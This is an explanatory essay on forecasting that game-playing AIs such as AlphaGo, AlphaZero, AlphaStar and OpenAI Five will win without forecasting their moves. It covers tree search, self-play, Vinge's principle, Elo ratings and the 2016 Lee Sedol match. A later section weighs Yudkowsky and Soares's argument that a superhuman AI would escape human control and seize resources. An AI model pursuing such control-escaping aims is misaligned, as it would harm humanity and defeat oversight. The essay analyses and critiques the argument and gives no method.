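# Predicting that a game-playing AI will win without predicting its moves: AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

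## Four game-playing systems and the question they raise

Writers on artificial intelligence often claim that an observer can predict that a much stronger player will win a game without predicting how. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, illustrated this with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weak player has little hope of guessing Kasparov's next move against an ordinary grandmaster, but can predict with some confidence that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Yudkowsky calls anything that fits this description, human or not, an "optimization process". An optimizer, to use the shorter term, is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal, which in a game is winning.

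We can check the claim against actual games played by four programs from 2015 to 2019. AlphaGo played the board game Go. AlphaZero played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaStar played the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2. All four learned largely from games against themselves and went on to beat very strong opponents.

The claim leaves open whether anyone could have foreseen the moves and whether anyone could explain them afterwards. These are separate questions, because a surprising move may be easy to explain once the game is over, while a move that everyone expected may rest on calculations that nobody can follow. Both questions apply to the best-known surprise, move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, which Hassabis (2026) still singles out ten years later in *From games to biology and beyond*.

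### The four games

In chess and Go, two players take turns and both see the whole board, which game researchers call having perfect information. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. The game can end abruptly when a king is trapped, so a good player has to calculate concrete sequences of threats and captures. In Go, the players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them, and a stone's effect may show only much later, further ahead than anyone can calculate. Plaat gives estimates of 10^47 possible positions for chess and 10^170 for Go.

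StarCraft II runs in real time. Each player chooses one of three races with different units and buildings, gathers resources, raises an army and tries to destroy everything the opponent has built. Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough, so they have to send out scouts and guess at the rest. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a game lasts about ten minutes and that AlphaStar had roughly 10^26 choices at each step. Because speed matters as well as planning, they limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds.

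Dota 2 also runs in real time and hides most of the map, but it is a team game. Each team has five players, who control one hero each, and wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Teammates have to coordinate and infer what five unseen opponents are doing. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

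### How the programs choose a move

An invented position shows how the parts of AlphaGo and AlphaZero work together. Suppose it is the program's turn and it has three legal moves, A, B and C.

The policy network is a neural network that gives each possible move a probability of being played. Suppose it gives move A 60 per cent, move B 30 per cent and move C 10 per cent. These are the moves' priors, their probabilities before the program looks ahead. The value network is a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position. It outputs a single number, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

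Tree search is the looking ahead. The program tries a move, then a reply, then an answer to the reply, and after some steps it stops and has the value network judge the position it has reached. It credits that judgement to the move it started with. One such excursion is a simulation, and the program runs a great many of them before each move. To decide where the next simulation should start, it computes a score for every move. In Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the score has this form, apart from a constant that is set to 1 here:

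score = Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that started with this move, P is the move's prior, N is the number of simulations so far and n is the number of those that started with this move. The second term is a bonus. It favours moves with a high prior and shrinks as the program examines a move more often. After 16 simulations the invented position might look like this:

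| Move | Prior (P) | Simulations (n) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12 | +0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | +0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The policy network gave C only one chance in ten, so the search came to it late. But the one simulation that tried C went well, and C now has the highest score, so the next simulation starts there. If the opponent has a good answer, further simulations will find it, C's average will fall and the search will go back to A. If C's average stays high, C will have more simulations than A after twelve more. AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, so in that case it plays C.

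The program needs the networks because it cannot examine every possible game. With 35 choices at each of 80 moves, there are about 10^123 possible games of chess, and with 250 choices at each of 150 moves, there are about 10^360 of Go. The policy network lets the search avoid spending time on every legal move, and the value network lets it avoid playing every line out to the end. AlphaGo still played some lines to the end, using a cruder and much faster policy, and averaged the outcome with the value network's estimate. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

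AlphaStar and OpenAI Five do not search ahead when they play. Each has a policy network that turns the program's observations so far into probabilities for the possible actions, and the program samples an action from those probabilities. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to avoid search in AlphaStar because it requires a good model of how the game will continue, and such models of StarCraft are imperfect.

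### How the programs learn

Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against current or earlier copies of itself. AlphaZero has the purest form of it. It starts with random networks and the rules of the game, and plays both sides of every game with the help of its tree search. Each finished game then supplies two lessons, which the invented position can illustrate. Suppose the search stopped after 40 simulations and had spent 25 of them on C. Training pushes the policy network's probability for C up from 10 per cent towards 25/40, or about 63 per cent. And if the side that played C went on to win, training pushes the value network's estimate of that position towards +1. In symbols, AlphaZero adjusts its network to make this quantity small:

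(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1), v is the network's estimate of that result, π is the share of simulations that the search gave to each move, p is the probability that the policy assigned to that move, and the sum runs over all moves. The formula omits a term that keeps the network's weights small. AlphaZero has one network with two outputs, which do the same jobs as AlphaGo's two networks. A better policy improves the search in the next game, and the policy is then trained to match that better search.

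Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. They then improved a copy of that network by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and trained the value network on the improved copy's games. AlphaGo still took its priors from the original network that imitated humans.

AlphaStar also began by imitating humans, using 971,000 recorded games. Plain self-play works less well in StarCraft because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so a program that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies without improving. The developers therefore kept a "league" of past and present versions, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 per cent of its training games and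 older versions in the other 20 per cent. It did not start from human games, but human knowledge still shaped it. Berner and colleagues rewarded it for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and hand-written rules set the order in which heroes bought items.

AlphaGo's value network learned from games in which both sides used the same policy. Its estimate is a forecast of who would win if two players using that policy continued from the current position, and it contains no information about the particular human opponent.

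### The systems compared

| System | Year | Developer | Training began from human games? | Searches when it plays? | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2015–16 | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players |
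| OpenAI Five | 2019 | OpenAI | No | No | Beat world champions OG 2–0; won 99.4% of 7,257 public games |

These results differ in kind. AlphaGo played short matches against named professionals. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes one of them, Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, as widely considered the greatest player of his decade. AlphaZero's chess opponent was another program, and both had one minute per move. AlphaStar's result is a rating, earned on the public StarCraft server against opponents the server assigned. It played under an anonymous account, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions do not measure how well it would hold up against opponents who could play it repeatedly.

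OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. People often quit games they are losing, and Berner and colleagues counted every abandoned game as a win for the program. These games made up 3,140 of the 7,215 wins behind its 99.4 per cent win rate, though a small number were probably abandoned for other reasons, such as a lost connection.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

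Someone who calls one of these programs unpredictable may be talking about its next move, its style of play or the result of the game.

The next move is the narrowest thing a forecaster can try to predict. In Go, a blind guess would be right about once in 250 tries. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions several times a second, so there is little point in a spectator forecasting its exact next action. A spectator will more naturally try to guess where a hero is heading or whether the team is about to fight.

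How unpredictable a move is also depends on whether a beginner, a professional or a rival program is guessing. Someone with a copy of the program could come close to predicting every move if the program always plays the move its search rates highest. A copy of OpenAI Five would predict its actions less reliably, because the program draws them at random from the probabilities its network produces. Even a perfect copy would give only the probability of each action.

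A program's style consists of habits that persist over many moves and games, such as which openings it favours, how readily it gives up pieces and how early it attacks. People who have played someone at their club for years can usually describe his style but still get his next move wrong. An opponent may also guess many individual moves correctly, since they are often obvious recaptures or forced replies, and miss the plan they belong to.

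Yudkowsky measures the belief that Kasparov is the better player by how much probability an observer puts on "Kasparov wins", as against a draw or a win for the other side. Because games can be drawn, predicting who will win a match is different from predicting who will win each game. AlphaZero clearly won its match against Stockfish and lost none of the 100 games that Silver and colleagues report, but 72 were draws, so a forecaster who had predicted an AlphaZero win in every game would have been wrong 72 times.

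## Why a stronger player's victory should be easier to predict than its moves

The argument started as a remark about writing fiction. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human being with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that all writers face this problem when they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI safe, opens with his account. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* states the short version, called Vinge's Law, as "characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors". An author would have to be just as smart as such a character to know what it would think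 of next.

Readers will accept an author's statement that a genius character won the chess tournament, but the author cannot write down the winning moves without copying them from somebody who plays that well.

Yudkowsky turned this into a claim about forecasting in two essays published on consecutive days in October 2008. The first, *Expected Creative Surprises*, distinguished the surprises of a clever opponent from the noise of a random number generator. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) later took a motto from it. The second essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, added to the Kasparov example a drive to the airport. A friend is driving in a city that the passenger does not know. The passenger cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is sure enough of arriving to get in when his flight is about to leave. He would make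 the same forecast if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different.

Yudkowsky compares this with a coin that starts on heads and turns over once a minute. We can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn. But the same rule also gives the coin's face at every minute in between, while the passenger can predict only the destination, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets.

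### What the forecaster has to know

Arbital's contributors later named both halves of the argument. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, would move in each position could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up their ability to foresee its play, but they still knew that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is the resulting state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of the agent's next action and more sure of the final result.

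Predicting the result depends on knowing the goal. A passenger who doesn't know where the friend is heading can't predict the turns or the destination. It also depends on knowing that the agent is strong in this particular setting, because an excellent driver may still miss the airport in a city he has never seen. In a game, strength is also relative to the opponent. Kasparov's skill would justify predicting that he beats an ordinary grandmaster, but not that he beats Stockfish.

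The claim also requires perfect play to be out of reach, so it fails in tic-tac-toe, where most adults who have played a few games know the best moves. The first player can always force at least a draw, so, as AISafety.info points out, no opponent, however capable, could beat such an adult who goes first. A superior intelligence's moves would hold few surprises, and its superiority would not bring victory. Some chess endgames are similar. Any experienced player knows how to win with a king and rook against a lone king, and a grandmaster has little room to do anything astonishing there.

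### RandomBlue

A game's result is easier to predict than its moves partly because there are fewer possibilities. A chess game has three possible results, while a player has about 35 legal moves each turn, so even a random guess is more likely to be right about the result. A thought experiment in Arbital also shows that two opponents can be equally hard to predict move by move and still warrant opposite forecasts of the result.

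Suppose a club player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. Suppose also that her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the moves she gives a 10 per cent chance are played about one time in ten. She could achieve this with no idea which move Deep Blue will choose, for example by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance. She can do better than that because she recognises obvious recaptures and gross blunders, but she is often unsure.

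A second, hypothetical program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position. Her forecasts of the two programs' next moves are therefore identical in every position, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

An example with numbers shows how both expectations can be right. Take 1,000 positions, each containing one odd-looking move to which she gives 10 per cent. Deep Blue plays the odd move in 100 of them, as her forecast implies. Suppose the odd move is best in those 100 positions and a mistake in the other 900. RandomBlue also plays the odd move about 100 times, but in positions picked at random, so it is a mistake about 90 times and best only about 10 times. She is right in both cases about how often the odd move will appear, but unlike Deep Blue, she cannot tell the 100 positions from the 900.

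RandomBlue's mistakes accumulate over a whole game. Suppose that in each position she assigns 90 per cent probability to moves that keep the position sound and 10 per cent to moves that spoil it. In a game with 40 moves for each side, the probability that RandomBlue never spoils its position is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent.

| Chance that each move is sound | Chance of 40 sound moves in a row |
|---|---|
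| 90% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

The calculation treats the moves as independent of one another and does not account for whether the opponent notices a mistake. A weak opponent will miss some, but RandomBlue makes four such mistakes in an average game, and the club player probably needs to punish only one. RandomBlue is a worse player than she is, because she always plays the move she thinks best, while RandomBlue plays it only as often as she expected Deep Blue to.

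RandomBlue blunders only because her forecast is poor. If she gave a probability of zero to every move Deep Blue would never play, RandomBlue would never play those moves either. As her forecasts improve, RandomBlue plays better, and with perfect forecasts it would play exactly like Deep Blue. The thought experiment therefore measures the quality of her forecasts. Randomness by itself does little harm. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also draw their actions from probabilities, and they play very well. Training shaped their probabilities by the results of millions of decisions, whereas RandomBlue's contain only what a club player knows.

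A forecast for every move does not settle the forecast of the result. It would for someone with unlimited computing power, who could follow every sequence of moves to the end, see which moves win, and adjust the probabilities accordingly. Arbital attributes the difference to our lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to see everything that follows from what one already knows. The club player knows the rules of chess, which in principle are enough to find the best move, but she cannot do the calculation. Her belief that Deep Blue can do more of it is extra knowledge that her list of probabilities does not include.

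### What a surprise should do to the forecast

The same unexpected move should therefore make her expect to win sooner if RandomBlue plays it, but to lose if Deep Blue does.

Arbital derives this from how Deep Blue chooses moves. Deep Blue estimates the value of each move and plays the one with the highest estimate. If it plays move z where she expected move x, it rated z above x. It may have rated x lower than she did, but it also had to rate z above every other move, including several that she liked, so the most likely explanation is that z is better than she realised.

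An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be and what it depends on. Suppose a program can choose between an obvious move, which gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning, and an odd one. The club player is 95 per cent sure that the odd move is a mistake, which would leave the program a 10 per cent chance of winning. She allows a 5 per cent chance that it is a brilliant move she does not understand, which would give the program a 95 per cent chance. Suppose also that the program can tell which move is better and plays it 999 times in 1,000.

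The probability that the odd move is brilliant and the program plays it is then 0.05 × 0.999, or 0.04995. The probability that it is not brilliant and the program plays it by mistake is 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00095. Once she has seen the move, the odds are about 50 to 1 that it is brilliant, and her estimate of the program's chance of winning rises from 71 to 93 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for weaker programs, and for a RandomBlue built from her forecast of the strongest one. Each figure assumes strong play after that move, so it overstates RandomBlue's chance of winning.

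| Opponent | Its chance of winning before the move | Its chance after the odd move |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the worse move once in 1,000 times | 71% | 93% |
| Plays the worse move once in 100 times | 71% | 81% |
| Plays the worse move once in 10 times | 65% | 37% |
| RandomBlue | 67% | 14% |

So a surprising move is a bad sign for the weaker side only if the opponent makes mistakes much less often than the observer overlooks good moves. If the opponent picks the worse move one time in ten, the observer's natural reaction, that he has blundered, is right. An observer who has never seen the opponent play cannot tell from the surprise alone which kind of opponent he is.

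The rule has another limit. A program's choice of move shows that it rated that move above the alternatives, but it may have rated all of them badly. If a player gives up his queen for no visible reason when he has several comfortable moves, his opponent should suspect a trap. But in a position that was already lost, the sacrifice may have been the least bad move he could find, or one of many equally hopeless ones. A strange move should therefore raise the estimate of victory most when the player also had good ordinary moves.

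### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents unpredictability as an impossibility result. He defines it as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof, for a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
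2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which contradicts step 3. So the supposition is false.

This is the general form of the Deep Blue argument, and how much it proves depends on what "accurately" means in the opening step. The contradiction arises if someone can predict, and therefore reproduce, every decision. It disappears if they can predict only nine out of ten, so the proof rules out only a perfect record of predictions.

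A forecaster who guesses each of a program's 40 moves with 90 per cent accuracy gets the whole game right only 1.5 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for RandomBlue. He cannot predict the program in the sense the proof uses, though to an observer he would seem to predict it rather well. He might still lose to it every time, because the four moves he misses on average could be the ones that decide the game. Yampolskiy grants that his result does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance. The move-matching rate, the share of positions in which a predictor's first choice is the move played, can be used to measure how much better it does.

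A person who predicts a program's decisions by running a copy of it can make the same decisions without becoming any smarter, so making the same decisions does not by itself show that the person is as smart as the program. Arbital excludes this case by restricting the principle to prediction "without machine aid", a condition that Yampolskiy's proof leaves out.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Neither the proof nor RandomBlue supports this. A position with only one legal move produces no surprise however wide the difference, and neither does a game of tic-tac-toe. In some positions, a very strong player may even be easier to predict than a weak one, because the strong player reliably finds the one good reply and the weak player might do anything. The argument shows that some uncertainty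 about a stronger player's moves must remain. It doesn't show that this uncertainty rises steadily with strength, although Arbital describes an observer who becomes "less sure" of the next move as confidence in the program grows.

Yampolskiy also writes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict only that their programs would try to win. This claim goes further than his proof. Even an amateur can predict that a strong program will avoid checkmate on the next move if it can, and that it will usually recapture when its opponent takes a piece.

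### Pinballs, thermostats and pencil and paper

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* soon raised objections in the comments. One argued that an unpredictable path to a predictable end can't be the mark of intelligence, because a pinball also follows one. Nobody can calculate the ball's path off all the bumpers, but everybody knows that gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

Other commenters replied that the end of the pinball's path follows from what we know about its steps. Wherever the ball is, it tends to move downwards, until it can go no further. In a simplified machine of tubes and junctions, where the ball goes left or right at random, we can calculate where it will land from the odds at every junction, without knowing what the ball is "trying" to do. With Kasparov, the odds for each move are not enough, and we also need to know that he is playing to win. Another commenter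 remarked that water doesn't flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. A chess player does something very similar when he gives up his queen to force checkmate.

The pinball would still land in the hole if we replaced each bounce with a random draw from our forecast of that bounce, because nearly every path leads there. RandomBlue replaces Deep Blue's moves in the same way, and it loses. Most sequences of legal chess moves do not lead to a win for Deep Blue, so its win is predictable only if something selects the moves that do. Yampolskiy blurs this distinction when he compares predicting an intelligent system to predicting a physical process without following its individual atoms.

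A commenter who knew control theory, the engineering of systems that hold some quantity steady, saw nothing remarkable in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter thought the drive to the airport and Kasparov's victory were cases of the same kind. We do not know how Kasparov finds his moves, but there is nothing mysterious about that, and his record shows that he can beat any ordinary master.

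This objection applies more to the air of mystery around the claim than to the claim itself, and most of it is right. But the thermostat's actions are hard to predict only for someone who can't read the room temperature, whereas Kasparov's moves are hard for an amateur to predict even with the whole board in view, because the difficulty lies in the calculation. The airport drive is like the thermostat case, because the passenger lacks only information. He may be a better planner than the driver, and with a map he could probably predict most of the turns. So the drive shows that a result can be more predictable than the steps towards it, but it doesn't support Vinge's Principle, which is about stronger and weaker minds. StarCraft and Dota 2 involve both difficulties. A spectator may fail to foresee an action either because the program worked out something better or because it had scouted something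 the spectator did not see.

A reader of Arbital argued that a person could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out its computations with pencil and paper. The reader asked whether the program is then better at chess than we are or only faster, and concluded that Vinge's Principle does not apply to such programs unless there is a time limit.

In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million in the one minute it had for each move. A person who worked through one position a minute, day and night, would need about nine years to predict a single move, and evaluating a neural network by hand would take far longer than a minute per position. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, so predicting one of its moves at the same rate would take about 8,000 years. However, Vinge's Principle describes only what a forecaster can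 work out with a given amount of time and equipment. It does not imply that the moves are beyond human understanding in some deeper sense, and a person who is shown a move afterwards and has a week to study it may be able to see why it was good.

### From Stockfish to superintelligence

In 2025 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, extended the argument beyond games in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that the people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

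They defend this kind of forecast on the book's website, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They could not predict Stockfish 17's moves without playing as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They extend this to AI systems that act in the real world, arguing that the smarter such systems are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they do and the easier it is to predict that "they'll reach whatever destination they were steering toward". In a footnote, they make the same point as the RandomBlue experiment, that a belief about the result contains more than one's guesses about the individual moves.

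According to a review in Lawfare, the book uses "goals" in the mundane sense that a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win, for instance when it defends its pieces and lays traps. None of this requires a machine to have feelings about its goals.

Critics doubt that the comparison with chess can support such a strong conclusion. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim and says the book defends it with "a daisy chain of thought experiments, unexamined premises" and verbal tricks instead of the extraordinary evidence it needs. This criticism is broad, but it applies to the comparison with chess because the forecast about Stockfish rests on facts already known from the game's rules and history.

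In chess, the rules fix the goal and make Stockfish's victory the same event as its opponent's defeat. The phrase "whatever destination they were steering toward" leaves the destination open, and someone who knows only that a driver will arrive can't say whether that is good or bad for the passenger. To predict that humanity loses, one must also assume that the AI's aims conflict with human survival or human control. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made some forecasts without appealing to a superintelligence's values, for instance that it would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought a much more detailed forecast might also be possible by considering the values of the superintelligence's creators, since those would determine what the world came to look like.

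Arbital gives a partial answer. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could infer that it carried electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so a forecaster may be able to predict them without knowing the final one. This gives some support to the prediction that a powerful system would gather energy and materials. It does not establish how much the system would take or whether that would harm anyone, and a forecast of human defeat depends on both.

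Chess also has a closed list of moves, so even when Stockfish plays a move that nobody considered, anyone could have listed it beforehand. Outside a game, an agent may have options that nobody else has thought of. Arbital's contributors, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, describe an agent that wins by means we "couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" even after a glimpse of them. Anyone who finds this plausible will take it as a further reason to bet on the stronger side, but it also makes the bet harder to check. We know that a chess player can beat a weaker one from the starting position, because people do it every day. Nobody has a comparable list of ways to take control of the world, and some imaginable ways are impossible, just as no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

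*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expresses enough confidence in AlphaZero to bet a person's life savings on it against all the world's grandmasters conferring over one move a day, a match that nobody has ever played. The paper is more cautious about the world beyond the game. It draws the lesson from chess programs that superintelligence is not omnipotence, because the starting position matters as well as skill. Chess gives both sides equal armies, and a strong player can remove his own queen before playing a beginner to make the game a contest. A forecast about AI and humanity therefore has to account for what each side starts with.

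We also expect Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster because he has beaten so many of them. Chess organisations summarise such results in Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings gives an expected score. We have no such record for a superintelligence against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they don't need one, because a system that humans could reliably outmanoeuvre would not be the kind they are talking about. This is a fair reply, but it makes the forecast conditional. If somebody builds an AI that is to humanity as Stockfish is to an amateur, and if its aims conflict with ours, it will probably get its way. People can still dispute how likely anyone is to build such a system, how large its advantage would be and what it would aim at, and chess results are not evidence about any of these.

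## How the winner is forecast, and when experts got it wrong

Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turn past results into a forecast by a simple formula. If a player's rating is d points above his opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.64 could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. The last two columns of the table assume a game without draws.

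| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Wins a best-of-five match | Wins all five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 75% | 11% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 99% | 62% |
| 800 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 95% |

After each game, each player's rating changes by a constant, often 20, times the difference between their actual and expected scores. A player with an expected score of 0.91 gains about 2 points for a win and drops about 18 for a loss, so a rating that is too high soon falls to the right level if the player keeps playing.

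The formula can also forecast a game between two people who have never played each other. If Anna is 400 points above Ben, and Ben is 400 above Carl, then Anna is 800 above Carl. The formula gives Anna odds of ten to one against Ben, Ben the same odds against Carl, and Anna odds of a hundred to one against Carl. This works only if results are mostly transitive, meaning that someone who beats Ben will usually also beat the people Ben beats, and the rules of chess don't guarantee that.

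Yudkowsky's 2025 short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is about Mr Humman, a club chess player who doesn't believe that ratings can predict results. He gives himself 40–60 odds against a visiting International Master, a title one step below grandmaster. A young woman, Tessa, looks up the formula and tells him that he would need a rating of about 2,330 to have those odds against a player rated 2,400. He replies that no single number can describe a chess player, because different players are better at different tactics. Tessa agrees that players have different strengths, but says that if those differences mattered much between clearly unequal players, ratings would fail to predict results, and they do predict them. Humman turns down a three-to-one bet that would be very attractive if his estimate were right, and he loses the game.

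Humman's argument is stronger than the story suggests when two players are close in strength. A favourite opening or a bad night's sleep can easily outweigh a rating gap of 30 points, but rarely one of 800.

Ratings also describe play under the conditions in which players earned them. The international chess federation, FIDE, keeps separate ratings for slow and fast games, because some players are much better at one than at the other.

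For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games, including team games. It stores two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill (μ) and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is (σ). The chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve, and β describes how much a player's performance varies from game to game. With the system's usual setting for β, about 4.2, a lead of 5 points gives an 80 per cent chance of winning if σ is 1 for both players. If one of them is a newcomer with a σ of 8.3, the same lead gives only 69 per cent. OpenAI could rate each new version of its program by playing it against older ones, and so follow its progress without organising a match against people every time. But such a rating only places a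 program among other programs.

### Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol

By early 2016 AlphaGo had played one formal match against a professional, beating Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It had no rating from games against players of Lee Sedol's strength, and people who knew Go well gave very different forecasts.

Lee predicted in February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He was a little less confident the day before the match, after DeepMind had explained to him how the program worked. "I now think AlphaGo can imitate human intuition a little bit," he told reporters, according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, which covered the same press conference, reported that he still expected to win.

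Most Go players agreed with him. In a January 2016 poll, 26 per cent expected Lee to win 5–0, 31 per cent expected 4–1 and 14 per cent expected 3–2, according to a copy daal later posted on a Go forum in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*. Professionals who studied the Fan Hui games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 per cent chance in each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. If the five games were independent, this would give it less than a 1 per cent chance of winning the match. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, instead thought AlphaGo and Lee Sedol had equal chances, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

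Hobbyist forecasters were more open to an upset. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters. On the eve of the match, the crowds on this site and another each gave AlphaGo about a 65 per cent chance of winning, which had hardly changed since early February. One forecaster, however, put the chance of a 5–0 win for Lee at 65 to 75 per cent, because he seriously doubted that the program would reach Lee's level any time soon.

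Although only DeepMind could test AlphaGo, it was less sure of winning than one might expect. Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that internal tests had made the team confident in its chances. But the team's only reference point against a human was the program's strength in October, and he added that one cannot know whether results against other programs measure its strength accurately until it plays a person.

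Lee had thought he might win 4–1, but AlphaGo beat him by that score. He said afterwards that the program was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

### What the games against Fan Hui could show

Before October 2015, few people expected a program to beat any Go professional soon. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that forecasters put the chance at 30 per cent before the Fan Hui match became known and 90 per cent afterwards, with the remaining doubt mostly about whether the match was official enough to count. Many Go players wrongly concluded from the same games that Lee Sedol would beat AlphaGo.

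The experts had some reason to favor Lee. Beating Fan Hui was weak evidence that AlphaGo could beat Lee, because Fan had ranked 633rd in the world at one point and differences in strength near the top are large. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* says a lifetime of training would not enable Fan to beat somebody like Lee. Experts had also found errors in AlphaGo's play, particularly poor awareness of the whole board.

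But a clean sweep of five games is very weak evidence of how much stronger the winner is. As the table above shows, a player 400 points ahead has a 62 per cent chance of winning all five, and a player 800 points ahead has a 95 per cent chance. Fan's defeat was therefore good evidence that AlphaGo was well above him, but it barely helped to settle whether AlphaGo was strong enough to challenge Lee. The experts had to judge that from the quality of the moves.

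AlphaGo's way of winning may have made the winner harder to forecast. It maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by fifty. When a human wins narrowly, the game has usually been close, but a program that gives up points to make its win safer can look weaker than it is. Some of the moves that experts took for errors may have been trades of this kind.

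The games were also out of date. AlphaGo was publicly known to have kept training for five months, and the version that played in Seoul was much stronger than the one Fan had faced. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, wrote after the match that he had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, "but with a big uncertainty" about how much the program had improved since October. He congratulated the seven people who had picked AlphaGo to win 4–1 in the forum's poll.

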